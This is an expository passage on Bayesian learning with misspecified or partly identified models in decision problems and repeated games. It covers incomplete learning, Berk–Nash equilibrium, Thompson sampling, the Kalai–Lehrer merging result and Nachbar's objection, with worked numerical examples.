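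A small gap makes the next observation less informative, so the estimate moves less, and the gap stays small. The factor in brackets is 1 on average, but multiplying by such factors repeatedly shrinks the gap. For example, raising the gap by 25% and then cutting it by 25% leaves 94% of it. The logarithm of the gap falls by about $1/(2V_t^2)$ per round on average, so at $V_t=4$ the gap typically shrinks by about 3% per round.

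The shrinkage weakens as $V_t$ grows, so perhaps the precision could still creep up to infinity. Kaji and colleagues show by contradiction that it cannot. If $V_t$ did tend to infinity, the sum of $1/V_t^2$ would have to be finite, since otherwise the shrinkage would add up without limit and choke off the growth. But if that sum is finite, the noise soon stops mattering, and the gap closes mainly because the average catches up with a spending level that has settled. The proof deduces that $|\Delta_t|$ is at most $CV_t/n_t$ for some finite $C$, which gives

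$$\frac1{V_t}-\frac1{V_{t+1}}\;\le\;\frac{V_{t+1}-V_t}{V_t^2}\;\le\;\frac{C^2}{n_t^2}$$

Summing these inequalities from round $t$ onwards shows that $1/V_t$ is at most about $C^2/n_t$, so $V_t$ must grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. But $V_t/n_t$ is essentially the average squared deviation of spending from its mean, which would go to zero if the firm learned the truth, because its spending would settle.

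### The transversality condition

The argument does not require the firm to maximise anything. Let $h(a,b)$ be the action that a rule prescribes to a player who is certain of $(a,b)$, and let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be its rates of change in the two arguments. The *transversality* condition is

$$h_b\neq h\,h_a$$

When a belief moves along the line of candidates that predict the same outcome at the current action, the intercept falls by $h$ for each unit the slope rises, and the prescribed action changes by $h_b-h\,h_a$. The condition therefore means that the action responds to changes of belief that data at the current action could not justify. For the myopic advertiser $h=b$, so this change is 1.

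A responsive rule prevents learning because the response multiplies the gap by a random factor each round, shrinking it.

If the rule is smooth near certainty and transversality holds, complete learning has probability zero under every normal prior that leaves both parameters uncertain. For almost every true $(\alpha,\beta)$ that meets these conditions, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. The same is true where the rule is constant near the truth, for instance because the firm has reached a spending cap. For the myopic advertiser, the only possible exceptions are true slopes at an end of the allowed interval and a set of parameters with area zero.

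The wrong estimate of the slope does not come from the prior, which has full support and satisfies Schwartz's condition. Doob's theorem does not apply, because it requires the infinite record to determine the parameter, and the record does not do so when spending settles too fast. Even before the first round, the firm assigns probability one to ending up with a wrong estimate.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a related problem with only one unknown parameter, in which the decision maker always acts as if the current estimate were correct. They show that with positive probability the estimates converge to an uninformative value, which may not be the true one.

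Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 firms with $\alpha=\beta=10$ and identical priors centred on the truth, differing only in the noise in their sales. After 5,000 rounds, the firms' estimates had almost stopped moving and lay close to the curve of steady states. About 56% of the firms overestimated the intercept, crediting too much of their sales to themselves rather than to advertising, and 44% underestimated it. The paper also proves that a firm stays near a particular wrong steady state with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if its prior is concentrated closely enough around that state.

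### Rules that aim at a target

Transversality fails for a player who keeps the predicted outcome at a target $y^*$ by choosing the action $h=(y^*-a)/b$. A rise in the estimated slope $b$ changes this action at the rate $-h/b$, and the fall in the intercept $a$ that keeps the prediction unchanged changes it at the rate $h/b$. The two effects cancel, so the player's action stays the same.

Kaji and colleagues analyse a player who chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 to keep $y$ as close to 0 as possible. If the prior is centred on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, with variance $s$ below 1/32 for each, the player learns both completely with probability at least $1-32s$, which is about 97% when $s=0.001$. If the true intercept is 0 and the true slope is 1, the player's beliefs also cannot stay forever near the wrong steady state with slope 2 while the slope precision stays finite.

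This player keeps correcting errors in the predicted level of the outcome. These errors come from averaging noise, so they and the corrections shrink only like $1/\sqrt t$. The sum of the squared corrections therefore diverges, but extremely slowly. When the true slope is near 1, the precision grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of rounds. With $s=0.001$ it starts at 1,000, so doubling it would take more than $10^{400}$ rounds. Over any practical horizon, this player is no better off than the advertiser whose precision stops growing.

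### Would a self-interested player experiment?

A player can learn the slope by occasionally spending more or less than seems best, but this may not be worthwhile. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved under general conditions that the beliefs of a player who takes the value of information into account converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of their cases but not in others. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, proved that beliefs and actions converge in the linear case for priors of any form.

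In a rough calculation, once the advertiser's spending has settled, a departure of size $d$ costs it $d^2/2$ in the current round and raises the precision of its slope estimate by about $d^2$. At precision $V$, errors about the slope cost the advertiser $1/(2V)$ per round on average, and the experiment lowers this by about $d^2/(2V^2)$. If all later rounds together have weight $\delta/(1-\delta)$, experimenting is worthwhile only while $V^2$ is below $\delta/(1-\delta)$. For $\delta=0.99$, the advertiser should stop experimenting at a precision of about 10, when the typical error in its slope estimate is still 0.3.

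*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the general result. For every discount factor below 1, an optimal policy leads to a wrong limiting slope with probability one. This is true for almost every true parameter at which the best action is unique and some further regularity conditions hold. So no policy with a positive chance of learning such a parameter completely is optimal.

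The earlier argument needs a smooth rule, but an optimal policy may jump between equally good actions. Kaji and colleagues show that, near certainty, every optimal action differs from a smooth rule by at most a multiple of $(1/n_t+|\Delta_t|)^2$. An error of that size does not affect the shrinkage of the gap.

They also simulated forward-looking advertisers with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true slope of 1. After 1,000 rounds, firms that started with an estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53, and firms that started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. Both groups began with a precision of 4, and by the rough calculation firms would stop experimenting at a precision of 1.2.

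Hammar and colleagues' defender draws a conjecture from her posterior and acts as if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, and it makes her experiment without meaning to. An advertiser who used it would spend an amount that varied around the estimated slope with variance $1/V_t$, so the precision $V_t$ would grow by about $1/V_t$ per round and reach roughly $\sqrt{2t}$. After 10,000 rounds the precision would be about 140, and the advertiser's total payoff would be about 140 lower than if it had known the truth from the start. The loss per round tends to zero, so a player who cares only about the long-run average loses nothing. A player who discounts the future at all could do better by experimenting less, but would then learn less.

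### Variation that costs nothing

Random changes in a player's own payoffs can make her vary her actions even if she isn't trying to learn. Esponda and Pouzo add a new shock to the payoff of each action in every round to explain how players come to mix actions in a steady state, but the same shocks can also supply missing data. If the advertiser's cost of spending shifts from round to round, so that its best spending is the estimated slope plus a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, the precision grows by about 0.01 per round without limit. A myopic firm would vary its spending this way because its best spending differs from round to round.

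The shocks work only if they are large enough to change the player's action. Suppose the defender's cost of restoring the server at once is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At $p=0.5$ she leaves the intruder alone whenever the cost exceeds 2.5, which happens about once in 740 nights. At $p=0.9$ the cost would have to exceed 4.5, which happens about once in a trillion nights.

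Private signals can have the same effect. Esponda and Pouzo point out that when players condition their actions on signals about the state of the world, those actions vary naturally, and this variation can identify what a player would otherwise have to take for granted. A self-interested player has reason to use such a signal because it improves her decisions. But how much her actions vary depends on what she already believes. Suppose the advertiser learns its profit margin before each round, and the margin varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its best spending is then the margin times the estimated slope. At an estimate of 8, the precision grows by about 2.6 per round, and at an estimate of 0.1 by only 0.0004, so a firm that wrongly believes advertising is almost useless is very slow to correct that belief.

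Signals also leave gaps in what a player learns when her opponent responds to the same circumstances as she does. A defender who leaves the server running on busy nights and restores it on quiet ones learns what the intruder does on busy nights. If he would behave differently on quiet nights, she has no data on the difference, and her beliefs about those nights remain whatever her prior implies.

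## When the best-fitting model depends on how one plays

The advertiser in the last section had the true model among its candidates and missed it because its spending stopped varying. If the true model is not among the candidates, the posterior can at most concentrate on the best-fitting ones, which depend on the actions that produced the data. For the defender with two detectors, the old detector's data favoured "no intruder" and the new one's favoured the aggressive intruder, but she switched between them on a fixed schedule. If she instead lets her beliefs decide which detector to run, her beliefs determine her actions, her actions determine the data, and the data determine her beliefs, so one has to solve for all three together.

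### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo defined the resting points of this loop in 2016. Take a single player first. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the fraction of rounds in which she takes action $x$, and let $K(\theta,\sigma)$ be the KL divergence of candidate $\theta$ averaged with these weights, as before. Write $\Theta(\sigma)$ for the candidates with the smallest $K(\theta,\sigma)$. The frequencies $\sigma$ form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief $\mu$ over the candidates that meets two conditions:

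- *Optimality*: every action with $\sigma(x)>0$ maximises her expected payoff under $\mu$.
- *Belief restriction*: $\mu$ gives weight only to candidates in $\Theta(\sigma)$.

In a game with several players, each has her own belief, and all the players' strategies together determine which candidate models best fit what she observes. If every player's candidate set contains the true model and the data identify it, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If every set contains the true model but the data only partly identify it, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

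These points matter because play cannot settle anywhere else. Suppose the player's action converges to $x^*$, and let $\Theta(x^*)$ be the set of candidates that fit best when she always plays $x^*$. The share of rounds in which she plays $x^*$ then tends to 1, so the posterior weight outside any neighbourhood of $\Theta(x^*)$ tends to 0. The posterior may keep moving, as it does for the learner who must choose between 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin. But the candidate set is compact, so some subsequence of the posteriors converges to a belief $\mu^*$, which gives weight only to $\Theta(x^*)$.

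The action $x^*$ must also be optimal under $\mu^*$. If some other action had a higher expected payoff under $\mu^*$, it would also have a higher one under all posteriors close enough to $\mu^*$, because expected payoffs vary continuously with beliefs. The player would then have preferred that action in infinitely many rounds, which contradicts the assumption that she settled on $x^*$.

The argument assumes that play converges. It does not show that play does converge, or that a given equilibrium can be the limit. Esponda and Pouzo prove a converse only for players who can make mistakes. They show that myopic players can converge to any Berk–Nash equilibrium if their choices are slightly suboptimal and the resulting losses vanish over time. The converse is false for players who optimise exactly.

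### A monopolist who never settles on a price

Yaw Nyarko published an example in 1991 in which play has no resting point, and Esponda and Pouzo work through a version of it in their 2026 survey. A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so her average revenue is 68 or 20, and she should always charge 2. She believes that sales are $a-b\times\text{price}$ plus normal noise with variance 1, where $a$ lies between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has $a=42$ and $b=4$, both outside the ranges she considers.

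If she always charges 2, she learns only that $a-2b=34$. The only candidate that fits is $a=40$, $b=3$, which predicts 10 sales at the high price and so revenue of 100. She will therefore switch to 10. If she always charges 10, she learns that $a-10b=2$. Every candidate on that line predicts between 26.8 and 30 sales at the low price, which would earn her at least 53.6 instead of 20, so she will switch to 2. Neither price is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, so her prices never converge.

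An equilibrium must mix the two prices, so she must be indifferent between them. This requires $2(a-2b)=10(a-10b)$, or $a=12b$. As long as she rarely charges 10, the best fit has $a=40$, the highest value she allows. She is then indifferent at $b=10/3$, where she expects a revenue of about 66.7 from either price. At that candidate, sales at the low price are on average 0.67 above her prediction, and sales at the high price are 4.67 below it. The first error calls for a smaller slope and the second for a larger one. Since a change in the slope alters the prediction in proportion to the price, each error counts in proportion to the price too:

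$$(1-\sigma)\times2\times0.67=\sigma\times10\times4.67$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of rounds at the high price. One round at 10 pulls as hard as 35 rounds at 2, so $\sigma=1/36$. Esponda and Pouzo check the other possible values of $\sigma$ and find no second equilibrium.

The monopolist never randomizes her price. In late rounds, charging 10 once brings lower sales than she expected and raises her estimate of the slope a little above 10/3. She then charges 2 for about 35 rounds on average, until slightly better sales than she expected bring the estimate down enough for her to charge 10 again. Her posterior converges to $a=40$ and $b=10/3$, but she is indifferent between the two prices there, so ever smaller changes in her beliefs are enough to change the price. Charging 10 costs her 48 in true revenue each time, or about 1.3 per round on average. Nyarko showed that if her candidates had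 included the true demand, her price would have converged to the best one.

### Following the frequencies

Esponda and Pouzo's definition gives the share 1/36 but does not establish that the monopolist's prices approach it. Esponda and colleagues show this by following the frequency of her actions instead of the actions or beliefs themselves. If $e_{t+1}$ is 1 when she charges 10 in round $t+1$ and 0 when she charges 2, then

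$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(e_{t+1}-\sigma_t)$$

She chooses her next price using her posterior, which in late rounds concentrates on the candidates that fit best at the current frequencies, so her choice depends approximately on $\sigma_t$ alone. The high price looks better to her when $\sigma_t$ is below 1/36, and the low price when it is above.

Since the steps shrink like $1/t$, it is natural to measure time by the sum of the steps so far, which grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. On this time scale, $\sigma$ changes at rate $1-\sigma$ when it is below 1/36 and at rate $-\sigma$ when it is above. At exactly 1/36 the player is indifferent, and any rate between these two is possible. A rule that allows a set of rates at some points is called a *differential inclusion*. It generally has more than one solution, because it must cover every way a player might break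 ties.

Esponda and colleagues prove that over any fixed stretch of the logarithmic clock, the actual frequencies eventually stay close to some solution of the inclusion. If all solutions approach the same point, and do so within a common time wherever they start, the frequencies converge to that point with probability one. The monopolist's problem meets this condition. If she had charged 10 in each of her first 100 rounds, she would need to charge 2 in the next 3,500 to bring the share of rounds at 10 down to 1/36.

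Showing that the frequencies stay close to some solution doesn't rule out that they converge to an unstable resting point, because a solution that starts exactly at such a point stays there. To rule this out, one has to show that the noise in the data keeps pushing the process away from the point.

The frequencies of actions may also fail to converge. Suppose the learner who considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads for a fair coin now bets on it in each round. A correct bet pays 1, and she can take a sure 0.6 instead of betting. If her prior is even, she bets on whichever side has come up more often so far and takes the sure payment when the two are level. The lead is equally likely to move either way in each round, and the share of rounds in which heads lead keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. So does the share of her bets that are on heads. In the long run she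 wins half of her bets, so she would have earned more by taking the sure payment in every round.

### Which equilibria can be limits

The coin bettor still has Berk–Nash equilibria. Both candidates fit equally well whatever she does, so the equilibrium's restriction on beliefs allows any belief over the two. Always betting on heads is optimal if she is certain of 3/4, always betting on tails if she is certain of 1/4, and always taking the sure payment if she gives the two equal weight. But she never settles on any of these strategies, because her posterior never converges.

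Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, therefore strengthen the definition. An action is a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under every belief that puts weight only on the best-fitting candidates, not just under one such belief. They prove that if play converges, its limit is a uniform equilibrium, however much the player values the future. None of the coin bettor's three actions is a uniform equilibrium. The proof assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, candidates that agree with the truth about which outcomes are possible, and a prior that does not put too little weight near any candidate in its support.

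If the action is also the only optimal one under each of these beliefs, the equilibrium is *uniformly strict*. Fudenberg and his co-authors show that play converges to such an action with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if the player's initial beliefs are close enough to the candidate models that best fit the data that action generates. Esponda and Pouzo report that the converse also holds, so a single action is stable in this sense exactly when it is a uniformly strict equilibrium.

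For example, suppose the defender's new detector costs more to run than the old one, and she pays for it only while she thinks the aggressive intruder is more likely than no intruder. Then it is a uniformly strict equilibrium for her to run the old detector forever, certain that there is no intruder. It is also one for her to run the new detector forever, certain of the aggressive intruder.

Let $r_t$ be her odds of "aggressive" against "no intruder". With the old detector, as before, the alerts in 30% of rounds each multiply these odds by 2.5, and the quiet rounds by 0.625. For the odds raised to the power 0.257, the expected factor per round is

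$$0.3\times2.5^{0.257}+0.7\times0.625^{0.257}\approx1$$

so $r_t^{0.257}$ is a martingale. It is also never negative, and the chance that such a martingale ever rises to $c$ times its initial value is at most $1/c$. If she starts at odds of a million to one in favour of "no intruder", her odds return to even only if $r_t^{0.257}$ rises by a factor of about 35. The probability of that is at most 3%. Otherwise she keeps the old detector forever and her certainty grows. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii introduced this use of powers of the posterior odds, which brings martingales back into a setting where Doob's argument fails.

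Near an equilibrium, then, the data from the player's own actions keep her there. Convergence is less certain from an arbitrary prior. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that play has a positive chance of converging to a uniformly strict equilibrium from every full-support prior if the player thinks that her actions do not affect the outcomes, or if she is sufficiently patient and thinks that the outcomes of one action carry no information about those of the others. They also give an example outside these cases in which the equilibrium is unique and uniformly strict, but play has no chance of converging to it from at least one full-support prior.

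### The overconfident worker

Play does settle in an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from work by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack. A worker chooses an effort $x$ and produces $(\alpha^*+x)\theta^*$ on average, where $\alpha^*$ is her ability and $\theta^*$ the return to effort. She is sure that her ability is $\alpha$, which is higher than $\alpha^*$, and tries to learn only the return. If her effort stays at $x$, the best-fitting return is the one that explains her average output:

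$$\theta(x)=\theta^*\,\frac{\alpha^*+x}{\alpha+x}$$

This is below $\theta^*$ at every level of effort. The return is the only parameter she is uncertain about, so she attributes the missing output to a lower return.

Let the true ability and the true return both be 1, let her believe that her ability is 2, and let effort $x$ cost $x^2/2$. She then chooses an effort equal to the return she believes in, while the best effort is actually 1. She starts with the correct belief about the return, so she chooses effort 1. She expects to produce 3 but produces 2, which she can explain only by a return of 2/3. When she lowers her effort to 2/3, her output falls to 1.67, and she infers a return of 0.625. At an effort of 0.625, she infers a return of 0.619. Her effort converges to about 0.618, the solution of $x=(1+x)/(2+x)$.

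At that point her model predicts her output exactly, because $(2+0.618)\times0.618$ and $1+0.618$ are both about 1.618. She differs in this from the monopolist, whose best fit gets the sales at both prices wrong forever. She earns 1.43 per round, less than the 1.5 she would have kept earning if she had ignored all the data and kept her initial belief.

She faces the advertiser's problem, except that her candidate models don't include the true one. Her output is linear in effort, with an intercept and a slope both equal to 1, but she considers only models in which the intercept is twice the slope. Only one point on the curve of steady states satisfies this restriction. Because she has ruled out the true model, experimenting with other levels of effort would not lead her to it.

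The worker's beliefs converge while the monopolist's prices don't, partly because the worker can adjust her effort by small amounts and the monopolist must jump between prices. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge when the unknown quantity and the action are both continuous and a single number summarises the player's beliefs. The error in the worker's effort is also in proportion to her error about her ability. If she believed her ability was 1.01 instead of 1, her effort would settle at 0.995.

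### Learners who sample from the posterior

So far the player has always taken the best action given her whole posterior. Hammar and colleagues' defender instead uses Thompson sampling, acting on a single draw from the posterior. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies such learners. In its simplest case, there are two actions and two candidate models, and each model recommends a different action. The outcome depends on the sign of the KL gap between the models under each action.

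If one candidate fits better under both actions, the posterior converges to it. If each candidate fits better under the action it recommends, the posterior converges to one or the other, depending on chance and the prior. The second case applies to a defender who draws "no intruder" or "aggressive intruder" from her posterior each round and runs the detector it recommends. Once she is nearly certain of one model, she almost never tries the other detector, and the data from the recommended one strengthen her belief.

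The third case is the reverse, in which each candidate fits worse than the other when the player acts optimally for it. Dai and colleagues illustrate it with a firm that misjudges how sensitive its customers are to price. For example, suppose true sales average $15-2p$ at price $p$, but the firm believes the average is either $12-p$ or $8-p$. Without costs, the best price is 6 under the first candidate and 4 under the second. At 6 the firm sells 3 units on average, while the candidates predict 6 and 2, so an average round multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 55. At 4 it sells 7 units on average, while the candidates predict 8 and 4, so an average round multiplies the odds in favour of the first by the same factor.

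Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior then never converges, though its distribution does. Over time, the probability that the firm's belief lies in any given range approaches a positive value that doesn't depend on its initial belief. The firm keeps switching prices even though the market never changes.

They regard this outcome as outside the Berk–Nash framework because neither the beliefs nor the prices settle. The long-run price frequencies, however, form a Berk–Nash equilibrium for a firm that must choose between the two prices. If the distribution of the log odds is stable, the log odds cannot drift, so the firm must charge each price half the time, and at those frequencies the two candidates fit equally well. A firm that gave the candidates equal weight would expect sales of $10-p$ and hence a revenue of 24 from either price. The sampling firm seldom holds the equal-weight belief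 that supports this equilibrium.

A larger set of candidate models removes the cycling. If the firm considers every intercept and chooses the best price given its posterior, it can settle at a price of 5, where it sells 5 units, as $10-p$ predicts. Dai and colleagues point out that the same mistake about the slope leads to a stable equilibrium with the larger set and to endless switching with the smaller one.

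With more than two candidate models, each action changes several log odds at once. Beliefs can keep moving among all the candidates only if some mixture of the recommended actions makes the average change in each of these log odds zero. If no mixture does, the posterior probability of at least one candidate goes to zero, and the same test applies to those that remain. Dai and colleagues expect that with many candidates the posterior usually ends up on one or a few of them, because the conditions for beliefs to keep moving among all of them become harder to meet.

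### When a very small error is enough

In the example of the overconfident worker, a small error had a small effect. Frick, Iijima and Ishii found a case, retold by Esponda and Pouzo, in which a small error has a large effect. A person wants to know whether her talent $\theta$ is low or high. In each round she chooses an effort $x$ and succeeds with probability $x\theta+\beta^*$, where $\beta^*$ is the chance of succeeding by luck. She slightly underestimates $\beta^*$. Effort is costly and is valuable to her only while she is uncertain, so her effort tends to zero as she becomes certain that her talent is low or that it is high.

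Suppose her true talent is 0.2, the alternative is 0.6, and she believes the chance of lucky success is 0.30 when it is 0.31. At an effort of 0.02, she succeeds with probability 0.314. The true talent predicts 0.304 and the high talent predicts 0.312, so the high talent fits better, as it does at every effort below 0.025. If she becomes nearly certain that her talent is low, she lowers her effort until her unexplained successes become evidence for high talent and her belief shifts back. If she becomes nearly certain that her talent is high, the same successes strengthen that belief. She ends up certain of high talent whatever her true talent, and a smaller error about luck only lowers the effort at which this begins.

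The effect depends on data that become almost uninformative. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, show that in a game, an arbitrarily small error can prevent learning even when the data remain informative in every round. They make the following assumptions:

- Two players start from the same prior over an unknown state $\theta$, which never changes. Its density is continuous and positive on a closed interval.
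- Neither player sees the other's actions. Both see the same output, which depends on both actions, the state and a fixed parameter $a$, plus normal noise.
- Player $i$ is sure that the parameter is $A_i$, which may differ from $a$.
- Each player overestimates how far the other shares her view. Player 1 thinks that player 2 believes in $\gamma A_1+(1-\gamma)A_2$, where $\gamma$ is above 0, and she thinks that this is common knowledge.
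- In each round, each player works out an equilibrium of the one-round game between herself and the opponent she imagines, and plays her part in it.

In their main example, two people work on a joint project and choose how much to shirk, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output is $a-\theta(x_1+x_2)$ plus noise, where $a$ is the team's capability. The true value of $\theta$ is 0.8, and the prior is uniform between 0.7 and 0.9. Each player's payoff is the output plus $x_i-x_i^2/2$, so her best choice of $x_i$ is 1 minus her estimate of $\theta$. With $\gamma=1$, she assumes that the other player's estimate equals hers.

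Suppose first that both players are right about the capability but their estimates of the state have drifted apart, to 0.81 for player 1 and 0.79 for player 2. Player 1 shirks by 0.19 and assumes that player 2 does too, but player 2 shirks by 0.21. Average output is therefore $a-0.8\times0.40=a-0.32$. Player 1 thinks that total shirking was 0.38, so she needs a state of $0.32/0.38\approx0.842$ to explain the result. Player 2 thinks that it was 0.42, so he needs a state of about 0.762. The estimates that fit the data are thus farther from the true state of 0.8, and from each other, than the players' current estimates. Near the true state, the gap between them is four times as large.

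A player's belief is roughly the average of all such estimates so far. While the gap between the two beliefs is small, it therefore grows in proportion to the cube of the number of rounds. A gap of 0.0001 after 1,000 rounds would reach about 0.1 after 10,000.

If both players have the same view of the capability, their beliefs never diverge. They start from the same prior, see the same output and interpret it in the same way, so each is right to assume that the other agrees with her. Their beliefs then converge to the truth, or close to it if they share a small error. But if player 2 overestimates the capability even slightly, the same output moves the two beliefs by different amounts, and the noise keeps pushing them apart. With an overestimate of 0.003, there is still a steady state very close to the truth, where the players' estimates are about 0.805 and 0.803, but Murooka and Yamamoto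 prove that the beliefs converge to it with probability zero. In the example, one player ends up certain of 0.7 and the other of 0.9.

They do not claim that real players would stay at these extremes. The player who is certain of 0.9 expects an output of $a-0.18$ but gets $a-0.32$ on average, and the other expects $a-0.42$. If these gaps persisted, the players might come to doubt their models. The firmer conclusion is that the players' beliefs cannot stay near the truth.

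To prove this, Murooka and Yamamoto had to rule out convergence to unstable resting points, which the differential inclusion alone does not do. They extended Robin Pemantle's 1990 theorem to normally distributed noise. Under this theorem, a process does not converge to an unstable point if the noise keeps pushing it off the few paths that lead there. In the example, those paths form a curve through the steady state. If the players' views of the capability are equal, the noise moves their beliefs only along that curve, so the theorem does not apply.

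The result does not hold in every game, and in the August 2026 revision of the paper, Murooka and Yamamoto state it for a class of games. In the 2025 version, output must be linear in the state, and the signal must remain informative whatever the players do. When a player's estimate of the state rises and she thinks the other player's has risen equally, the output she expects changes directly, and also indirectly because she expects both of them to act differently. The main condition is that the indirect effect has the opposite sign and is larger. In the shirking example it is four times as large. In a market where two firms choose quantities and must learn how the price responds, the condition holds only if each firm's marginal cost is falling at the equilibrium quantity.

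This failure comes from each player's wrong prediction of what the other does, which starts small and grows as they learn. The players' errors about the capability are not enough to produce it. If each player knows the other's view, so that $\gamma=0$, beliefs converge to a state near the truth. But even if one player makes no mistakes and knows exactly how the other is biased, the probability of convergence to an approximately correct state is still zero.

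## Opponents who are learning too

In the shirking example, the two players' beliefs diverged because each had a wrong model of how the other was learning. To have the right model, a player must learn a strategy that itself involves learning. Although a Bayesian's behaviour changes as she learns, her strategy is fixed, because her prior, payoffs and tie-breaking rule determine a single function from histories of play to probabilities over her actions. Her opponent can put candidates for this function in his prior. But her strategy depends on her prior over his strategies, and his depends on his prior over hers, so it isn't obvious that both players' priors can include the other's true strategy.

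### Absolute continuity and merging

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) analyzes players who are all learning while they repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs but not the others', sees everyone's actions after each round, and plays a best response to her prior over the opponents' strategies, discounting future payoffs.

Let $P$ be the probability distribution over entire histories that the players' actual strategies generate, and let $Q$ be the distribution that one player expects, given her own strategy and her prior. *Absolute continuity* requires that every event with positive probability under $P$ also has positive probability under $Q$. The stronger *grain of truth* condition requires her prior to put some weight $\lambda>0$ on the opponents' exact strategies, so $Q(E)\ge\lambda P(E)$ for every event $E$.

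The conclusion about beliefs comes from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on the merging of opinions. Its core is a likelihood ratio. Let $h_t$ be the history up to round $t$ and

$$L_t=\frac{P(h_t)}{Q(h_t)}$$

Under $Q$, this ratio is a nonnegative martingale, so it converges. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit is finite and positive on the histories that actually occur. The true probability of the next $k$ rounds, divided by the probability the player gives them, is $L_{t+k}/L_t$, which therefore tends to 1. Blackwell and Dubins proved the stronger result that the two distributions come to agree on all future events at once.

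A grain of truth also limits the total error. It keeps $L_t$ from ever exceeding $1/\lambda$, and the expected value of $\ln L_t$ under the truth is the sum of the expected KL divergences of the player's forecasts so far. These divergences therefore add up to at most $\ln(1/\lambda)$ over the whole infinite game. If the prior weight on the true strategy is one in a million, the total is at most 13.8 nats. A forecast that misses the probability of an action by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 nats to this total, so the player makes fewer than 700 such forecasts on average, however long she plays.

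Absolute continuity is weaker than a grain of truth in one respect, because it concerns only play that can occur. If an opponent would retaliate against a defection, but the player's prior contains only opponents who never retaliate, absolute continuity can still hold as long as nobody ever defects.

Absolute continuity is also demanding because it can fail even when the player's forecasts converge to the truth. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin every round and the player has a uniform prior on the probability of heads. Her posterior is consistent, and her forecast for the next round tends to 50%. But the share of heads tends to exactly one half with probability 1 under the truth and 0 under her prior, so absolute continuity fails. Her accumulated divergence grows without limit, roughly like $\tfrac12\ln t$.

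### Prediction without identification

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3 per round and mutual defection pays each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Both discount payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per round. Each considers only opponents who cooperate until some round $k$ (possibly $k=\infty$) or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever.

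Kalai and Lehrer used a set of this kind as an example. Once anyone has defected, every candidate predicts defection forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before that, the only choice is when to defect first. The best response therefore belongs to the set whatever the prior.

Suppose player 1 is 95% sure that player 2 will start defecting in round 10, and spreads the other 5% over the remaining candidate strategies. He defects in round 9 to act before she does. Player 2 is 95% sure that player 1 will never defect first, and she plans never to defect first herself. Both priors give some probability to the other player's actual strategy. From round 10 on, both players defect, as both expect, and this is a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

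Player 1 never finds out that player 2 would have kept cooperating. The candidates that start defecting in round 10 or later are all consistent with what he sees, so their relative odds stay at their prior values and he remains at least 95% sure that player 2 was going to start defecting in round 10. His discounted payoff from round 9 onward is 13, whereas continued cooperation would have given him 30.

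Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about behaviour has the same limits. For any $\varepsilon>0$, with probability one there is a time after which play closely resembles that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The players may still be wrong about what would happen off the path. We construct the equilibrium by changing the opponents' plans off the path to match each player's beliefs, as with the miner and the wrecker. This works because everyone sees who deviated, so the opponents' plans after a player deviates can follow that player's beliefs. The theorem does not cover the two banks that both keep a guard, because the burglar cannot tell which bank has dropped its guard.

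### Players who see only part of play

The merging theorem applies to any sequence of observations, so it also covers a player who does not see her opponents' actions. $P$ and $Q$ are then distributions over what she sees and does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates Kalai and Lehrer's result in this form. Each player models a "personal environment", which combines the game and the other players as they look from her position. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth about her own environment, play eventually becomes an $\varepsilon$-*subjective equilibrium*, where every player acts optimally given her model and her model predicts her observations almost correctly.

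A subjective equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium when monitoring is imperfect. Suppose a shopkeeper would profit from opening on Sundays if her rival across town stayed closed, and would lose money otherwise. The rival always stays closed, because opening costs him more than he could ever earn. She believes that he opens, and she could find out otherwise only by opening her own shop. So she never opens, and everything she observes is consistent with her belief. In the only Nash equilibrium, she opens. If she could see his shop every Sunday, she would eventually abandon her false belief. Kalai and Lehrer's equivalence between subjective and Nash equilibria therefore requires players to see each other's actions.

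In the intrusion game, absolute continuity can fail even if every finite record of alerts is possible under each of the defender's candidate models. If alerts sound independently in 30% of rounds and she considers only rates of 20% and 50%, both candidates give probability zero to a long-run alert share of 30%. She can become certain of the 20% rate, and her forecasts never merge with the truth.

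### Nachbar's objection

Kalai and Lehrer assume that the priors contain the truth and do not explain how players would come to have such priors. No prior, however broad, lets a player learn to predict every opponent. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who plays left for sure whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right for sure otherwise. The rule's forecast probability of left is then off by at least one half in every round.

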